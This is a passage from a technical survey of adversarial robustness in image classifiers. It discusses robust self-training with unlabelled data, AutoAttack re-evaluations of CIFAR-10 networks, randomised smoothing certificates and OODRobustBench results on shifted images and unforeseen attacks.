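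In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found a different cause, which unlabelled data can remove. They study linear regression without noise, where one model is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Even then, adding correctly labelled perturbed inputs to a small training set can raise the error on unperturbed inputs.

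Suppose the correct output is twice the first of three coordinates, and the only training input is (1, 1, 0), with output 2. Many weights fit this example, and the learner chooses the smallest ones, (1, 1, 0). If we add a perturbed copy, (1, 2, 1), whose correct output is also 2, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (4/3, 2/3, −2/3). These are closer to the true weights of (2, 0, 0), but the third coordinate now has a nonzero weight. If the coordinates of new inputs vary independently around zero, with a variance of 1 for the first two and 10 for the third, the mean squared error rises from 2 to 5.3.

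The learner makes this mistake because the labelled data don't show how much the third coordinate varies, which unlabelled inputs would reveal. Robust self-training trains the new model to match the ordinary model's predictions on unlabelled inputs while also fitting the perturbed copy. With unlimited unlabelled inputs, the weights in this example become (11/6, 1/6, −1/6) and the error falls to 0.33, below the original 2.

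Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression, robust self-training never makes the standard error worse than the ordinary model's. The procedure moves from the ordinary model to the nearest model that fits the perturbed copies, measuring distance by how much predictions differ on the unlabelled inputs. Because the true model also fits those copies, this step can't move the learner further from the truth. They also report that robust self-training improved both standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, as Carmon and colleagues had found in 2019. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, though, and robust self-training can't restore accuracy lost to the robust objective itself, as in the example with a strong adversary.

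### Computation as the obstacle

All the sample bounds above ignore computing time. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) argue in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that computing time may be the real difficulty. They show that, for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner allowed exponential time can find one from relatively few examples.

They then construct a task with two classes in many dimensions where the obstacle is computing time. A simple linear classifier separates the classes and is easy to learn, but it isn't robust. A small number of examples contains enough information to find a robust classifier, yet no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model can learn one, even for small perturbations. An algorithm in this model has access only to approximate averages over the data, such as the average gradient of a loss, and not to individual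 examples. Many common training methods work roughly like this, so more examples would not make them succeed on such a task.

The proof covers only statistical query algorithms and a task designed to be hard, so it doesn't establish that robust image classification is hard in the same sense. The 2026 results also leave a computational obstacle. Montasser's learner is efficient if RERM can be solved efficiently and $d^*$ is moderate, but nobody knows how to solve RERM exactly for large networks, and adversarial training with PGD only approximates it. The gains from generated images suggest that missing information was not the only limit on CIFAR-10, but we can't tell from them how much of the remaining shortfall is due to computation.

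## Whether the gains hold under stronger attacks and on new data

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so part of the gain from unlabelled images could vanish under a stronger attack on the same networks. It could also vanish under kinds of perturbation not used in training, or on images from a new source. Later tests of the 2019 networks suggest that most of the gain is real, but it is smaller under new attacks and on new images, where every network does much worse.

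### AutoAttack scores of the 2019 networks

In 2019 each group chose its own attacks. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack, their fixed suite of four attacks, on many published networks, so the scores are comparable. These are their CIFAR-10 results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, next to the robust accuracy previously reported for each network:

| Network | Additional training images | Reported before | AutoAttack |
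|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000, unlabelled | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 200,000, unlabelled | 56.30% | 56.03% |
| Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika | ImageNet, labelled | 57.4% | 54.92% |
| Rice and colleagues | None | 58% | 53.42% |
| TRADES | None | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Mądry and colleagues | None | 47.04% | 44.04% |

(The TRADES figures are for a budget of 0.031, which is about 1% smaller than 8/255 and so slightly favours TRADES.)

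Carmon and colleagues led TRADES by 7.1 points under their own PGD attack and by 6.5 points under AutoAttack, so they kept about nine tenths of the lead. A larger network can't explain the lead, because theirs has 28 layers and the TRADES network has 34. Rice and colleagues' network also has 34 layers and is twice as wide as the TRADES network, yet it scores 6.1 points lower than Carmon and colleagues'.

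The fairest baseline is the network that Carmon and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone, with the same architecture. It reached 54.1% under their attack, but the AutoAttack table doesn't include it. If AutoAttack lowered its score by 2.3 points, as it did for TRADES, the gain from the unlabelled images would be about 7.7 points instead of 8.4.

The result of Uesato and colleagues is harder to interpret. AutoAttack lowered their score by only 0.27 points, because they had already used the strong MultiTargeted attack. Their 106-layer network leads TRADES by 3.0 points under AutoAttack, compared with 3.7 under MultiTargeted and 6.5 under 20-step PGD. But when their network had the same depth as the TRADES network, it led by only 0.8 points under MultiTargeted, so it is unclear how much of the 3.0-point lead comes from the unlabelled images and how much from the extra depth.

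The network of Uesato and colleagues also scores 3.5 points lower than that of Carmon and colleagues under AutoAttack, although the two scored almost the same under 20-step PGD. Much of the difference comes from targeted attacks, which try each wrong class in turn. When Croce and Hein replaced the untargeted version of one attack with the targeted version, robust accuracy fell by 5.8 points for the network of Uesato and colleagues but by only 1.1 points for that of Carmon and colleagues. It fell by 0.9 points for TRADES, whose loss Carmon and colleagues also used, and by about 2 points for the networks of Mądry and Rice. The training loss may therefore matter here as well as the choice of images.

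The measured gain from pre-training on labelled ImageNet photographs depends more on the baseline than on the attack. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika reported a gain of 11.6 points over adversarial training from scratch. Under AutoAttack, their pre-trained network leads the network of Mądry and colleagues by 10.9 points, but it leads that of Rice and colleagues, who stopped training early, by only 1.5 points. Early stopping therefore provides most of the original gain without additional data. On CIFAR-100, the pre-trained network has a larger lead over that of Rice and colleagues, at 28.4% to 19.0%, although differences between the networks may explain part of it.

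### Whether the scores could fall further

Attacks stronger than AutoAttack are possible. Carmon and colleagues mention a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts that reduced the ImageNet-pre-trained network's accuracy to 52.9% on 1,000 images, a tenth of the test set. That is two points below its AutoAttack score, but with so few images, a difference of that size could be chance.

Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, provides evidence that suggests the networks trained with additional data have no large hidden weakness. It was less successful against them than the gradient-based attacks were, leaving the network of Carmon and colleagues at 66.6% accuracy and that of Uesato and colleagues at 66.4%. If a defence worked mainly by making gradients useless, Square Attack would probably be the more successful attack. This happened with another network in the same table, which the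 gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss left at 40.0% accuracy and Square Attack left at 20.4%.

Adding a second attack also barely lowered the accuracy of later networks trained with additional data. Croce and colleagues list the 70-layer network that Gowal and colleagues trained with Tiny Images at 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.87% under AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted. For a similar network by Rebuffi and colleagues, the figures are 66.58% and 66.56%.

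Networks trained with additional data ranked higher under stronger attacks. Before AutoAttack, several defences had a published robust accuracy above the 62.5% of Carmon and colleagues, including two at 68.7% and 66.9%. Under AutoAttack, those two fell to 36.5% and 26.9%, and the three networks trained with additional images had the three highest scores at this perturbation budget.

AutoAttack has not settled the original question about labels, however, because Croce and Hein didn't repeat the experiments with hidden labels, which had relied on PGD. For one of those experiments, certified accuracy provides a check that doesn't depend on any attack.

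### How randomised smoothing proves robustness

A smoothed classifier classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Carmon and colleagues used normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This heavy noise typically moves a colour value by about 64 of its 255 steps.

Suppose the network gives the winning class on a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies. An adversary who moves the image by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of copies by $r$. The shift does the most damage if the network's answer changes at a flat boundary and the adversary moves straight towards it. In that case the boundary lies at a distance of

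$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

from the image, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations. The winning class keeps its majority until the shift reaches $R$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no other shape of boundary is worse, so the smoothed classifier cannot change its answer within an ℓ2 distance of $R$. If 96% of the copies get the winning class, $R$ is 0.25 × 1.75, or about 0.44.

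Nobody can test every noisy copy, so the procedure draws 10,000 of them and computes a lower estimate of $p$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same class, the estimate is 99.93%, so the largest radius these settings can certify is 0.80.

A certificate for an ℓ2 ball also covers any ℓ∞ ball that fits inside it. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of 0.435, so a certificate with that radius guarantees robustness for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The usual budget of 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74, more than twice the maximum radius. The certified results below therefore apply to a much weaker adversary than the AutoAttack scores do.

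### Certified accuracy with unlabelled and generated images

Carmon and colleagues' smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 63.8% for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 when trained with 500,000 unlabelled Tiny Images, compared with 58.6% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The unlabelled images also raised standard accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. Over the range of ℓ2 radii tested, they raised certified accuracy by 3 to 5 points.

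This comparison isolates the effect of the images well. Both classifiers have the same 28-layer architecture and use the same loss, which rewards stable predictions under random noise. The self-trained network went through the CIFAR-10 images about 400 times instead of 100, but Carmon and colleagues also trained the baseline for 200 and 400 passes and saw no improvement.

Changing the loss improved certified accuracy more than adding unlabelled images did. With labelled data alone, switching from ordinary training on noisy images to the stability loss raised certified accuracy by 13 points at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about 3 points. A larger network added roughly another 2 points of certified accuracy. Comparing the final classifier with the best earlier result would therefore overstate the benefit of unlabelled data.

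Carmon and colleagues also repeated their SVHN hidden-label experiment with smoothed classifiers. Restoring the true labels raised both certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD by at most one point. A weak attack could have hidden a larger difference in the PGD results, but certified accuracy doesn't depend on an attack. However, the extra SVHN images are easy to pseudo-label, so this is the most favourable case for unlabelled data.

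When labels were scarce, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern as accuracy under attack. With 8,000 labels and the unlabelled images, the smoothed classifier had higher certified accuracy than the baseline trained on all 50,000 labels, although selecting the unlabelled images had used all 50,000. Penalising instability on the unlabelled images without giving them pseudo-labels also improved on the baseline, but by much less than self-training. Smoothed classifiers were more sensitive to irrelevant images than adversarially trained networks, so careful selection may matter more for certified robustness.

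Generated images can serve the same purpose as collected ones. Sehwag and colleagues reported gains of up to 7.6 points in certified ℓ2 accuracy, and *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) later also used images from diffusion models in certified defences.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set for one network took Carmon and colleagues 19 hours on two graphics processors, while their PGD attack took half an hour on four. Smoothed classifiers are also missing from the RobustBench leaderboard because their output involves randomness, although Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can be useful for certificates.

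### Testing with other attacks and other images

AutoAttack and the certificates use the original test images, and the attacks use the same type of perturbation as in training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed these conditions one at a time in *OODRobustBench*. They evaluated 706 networks, most of them adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and ran more than 60,000 attacks.

For the tests with unforeseen attacks, they kept the original test images and changed the perturbations. A network trained for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 faced six attacks:

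- two with familiar distance measures, an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 12/255 and an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5;
- ReColor, which changes the colours of the image;
- StAdv, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values;
- PPGD and LPA, which limit the change by a learned measure of how different two pictures look.

The tests with shifted images use the same type of attack and budget as in training but change the pictures. Half the score comes from four other datasets with CIFAR-10 classes. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 were made in the same way as the original dataset, CINIC consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs, and CIFAR10-R has artistic versions of the objects. The other half comes from the original test images damaged in 15 ways, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity.

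AutoAttack would have been too slow for so many evaluations, so the study used a faster attack called MM5. On the original test images, MM5's results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average, and they were similarly close on shifted images in a check of ten networks.

Average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 18 points on shifted images and, in a separate test, by 18 points under unforeseen attacks. These averages cover very different conditions, with drops of 30 points in fog and 38 on artistic images.

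### What additional images contribute

The benchmark includes several pairs of networks that help to show the effect of additional data. All figures are robust accuracies for CIFAR-10:

| Network and training budget | Additional images | Original test images | Shifted images | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 500,000 unlabelled | 59.8% | 36.7% | 31.1% |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ | None | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% |
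| Gowal and colleagues, ℓ2 | Yes | 80.6% | 56.2% | 30.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues, ℓ2 | None | 74.5% | 52.2% | 25.8% |
| RATIO, ℓ2 | Yes | 78.8% | 54.7% | 31.6% |
| RATIO, ℓ2 | None | 76.3% | 52.8% | 29.3% |

The two networks of Gowal and colleagues share a 70-layer architecture, and the two trained with RATIO, another training method, both have 34 layers. These pairs are better evidence about the effect of data than the first pair, whose architectures differ slightly.

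In all three pairs, the network trained with additional images is more robust on the original test images, on shifted images and under unforeseen attacks. The gain on shifted images is between 66% and 74% of the gain on the original test images. For Gowal and colleagues, for example, the gain is 4.0 points on shifted images and 6.1 on the original ones. Under unforeseen attacks the proportion varies more, from 64% to 93%.

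Li and colleagues describe these benefits in two ways that seem to conflict. Their introduction lists additional data among the techniques with "limited or no benefit" for robustness under such shifts, but their detailed results state that additional data improved both robustness and "adversarial effective robustness". Across hundreds of networks, robust accuracy on most kinds of shifted images follows a straight line when plotted against robust accuracy on the original images. Effective robustness is the amount by which a network's robust accuracy on shifted images exceeds what this line predicts. A technique that improves robustness on shifted images may therefore only move a network along the line, or may also lift it above the line.

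A rough calculation suggests that unlabelled images mostly move a network along the fitted trend line. On that trend, a network with perfect robustness on the original images would have about 66% on shifted ones. A line from the TRADES result to that point predicts 36.8% for the network of Carmon and colleagues, compared with a measured 36.7%. The same calculation for unforeseen attacks predicts 30.4%, compared with a measured 31.1%. Additional data still help under changed conditions, but only about as much as any other technique that raises the original score by the same amount.

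Whether the images are collected or generated makes little difference. For ℓ∞, the 70-layer network that Gowal and colleagues trained with collected Tiny Images had robust accuracies of 66.0% on the original images, 42.5% on shifted images and 34.0% under unforeseen attacks. Their network trained with generated images had 66.2%, 42.7% and 33.6%.

This similarity also answers a possible objection to the results on shifted images, that some of the supposedly new pictures may have been in the training data. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which also supplied the unlabelled images, and Carmon and colleagues removed near-copies of only the CIFAR-10 test images. The other network did just as well without this possible advantage, since its generative model was trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

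### Perturbations that training left out

Carmon and colleagues had already tested their network, trained at 8/255, with ℓ∞ budgets from about 2/255 to 10/255, and it kept its lead over TRADES at every budget. This fits Li and colleagues' broader finding that robustness to one ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget is a good predictor of robustness to another. The correlation is strongest when only the size of the budget changes.

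Among networks trained for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under the usual attack had almost no correlation with accuracy under StAdv or LPA, which use other kinds of perturbation. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 averaged 45.5% robust accuracy under the two attacks with familiar distance measures but only 19.1% under the other four. The average over all six attacks can therefore rise without much improvement against the least familiar ones, as may have happened with the 4.6-point gain for Carmon and colleagues' network.

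Changing what the network trains against can have a much larger effect than adding images. Perceptual adversarial training, which uses the learned measure of visual difference instead of an ℓ∞ ball, averaged 43.3% over the six attacks with a ResNet-50. It gave up some robustness to the usual ℓ∞ attack, under which its accuracy was only 28.6%. One of the unforeseen attacks was also fairly familiar to the network, since PPGD and LPA use the same sort of measure as its training.

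A method called hypersphere embedding seemed to avoid this trade-off. Its 34-layer network had a robust accuracy of 53.8% under the usual attack and 46.2% under the unforeseen ones, where the self-trained network had 31.1%. It ranked 70th on the original test but 3rd overall.

Results like this should be treated with some caution, because the attacks outside the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 families are single algorithms, not a varied suite like AutoAttack, and may miss adversarial examples. The choice of attack made a large difference for MMA, another method that did unusually well under unforeseen attacks. In Croce and Hein's tests, an MMA network had 50.3% robust accuracy under an untargeted attack and 41.7% under the targeted version. Li and colleagues also found that MM5 overestimated MMA's robustness, and used a stronger attack to evaluate it.

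### Data compared with network size and design

A larger network improves the original score more than it improves robustness to new attacks. Wang and colleagues trained 28-layer and 70-layer networks on tens of millions of generated images for the ℓ∞ budget. The larger network was 3.4 points more robust on the original images and 2.1 points more robust on shifted images, but only 0.6 points more robust under unforeseen attacks. It also trained on more images, so the effect of size alone may be smaller. Li and colleagues also tested network size and found that larger networks fell well below the trend for unforeseen attacks.

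The type of architecture can matter more than its size. This is easiest to see on ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255. Two networks from the same study, a convolutional one called ConvNeXt-B and a vision transformer called ViT-B, had these robust accuracies:

| Network | Original test images | Shifted images | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 52.4% | 20.1% | 26.1% |
| ViT-B | 48.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

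The transformer was 4 points less robust on the original images, but the two models were equally robust under both kinds of change. Vision transformers exceeded the trend by more than any other architecture Li and colleagues compared, which tests on the original images alone would not show.

Self-supervised pre-training brought no such benefit. Li and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained with ACL, the contrastive method of Jiang and colleagues, with one that had ordinary adversarial training. Both had 49.4% robust accuracy on the original images. On shifted images, robust accuracy was 30.1% with ACL and 30.2% without, and under unforeseen attacks it was 28.5% and 27.9%. Jiang and colleagues had found ACL 3.5 points ahead of TRADES in their own tests, but that lead disappeared when Li and colleagues used a stronger attack and a different supervised baseline.

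Methods designed for damaged images didn't help by themselves either. CARD-Deck, which led the RobustBench ranking for common image corruptions, had 83.5% accuracy on shifted images without an adversary but only 0.5% with one. Some training methods can create a specific weakness. Networks trained with HAT lost 46 points of robust accuracy when test images contained Gaussian noise, while the average loss was 9 points.

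### How far the present methods could go

If the straight-line trends continued, even perfect robustness on the original images would leave a large gap on new ones. Li and colleagues calculate these limits:

| Training data and budget | Shifted images | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 43% | 52% |

For some changes to the images, a large gain on the originals comes with only a small gain on the changed versions. On ImageNet, a gain of 10 points on the original images corresponds to a gain of only about one point on images with fog.

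These limits are extrapolations, not firm ceilings. When the study appeared, the best CIFAR-10 network for ℓ2 already had 36.7% robust accuracy under unforeseen attacks, above the estimated limit of 35%. The trend for shifted images is more reliable because the points lie closer to the line, but the networks that deviate from it tend to be the best ones. The limits describe what to expect from more of the same methods, including more data of the kinds tested so far.

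Unlabelled images can also help estimate robustness on a new source of images. Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of robust networks gave the same answer on adversarial examples, which needs no correct labels. Agreement on the original images closely predicted agreement on new ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.95 for images with impulse noise (1 would be a perfect straight line). Earlier work had used this kind of linear relationship to predict ordinary accuracy on new data without labels, and these results suggest that the same approach works for robust accuracy.

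All these tests used models that classify photographs. Saberi and colleagues' medical-image experiment measured only ordinary accuracy. For language models, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* compared ways of choosing generated prompts but did not measure how many human labels such prompts could replace.
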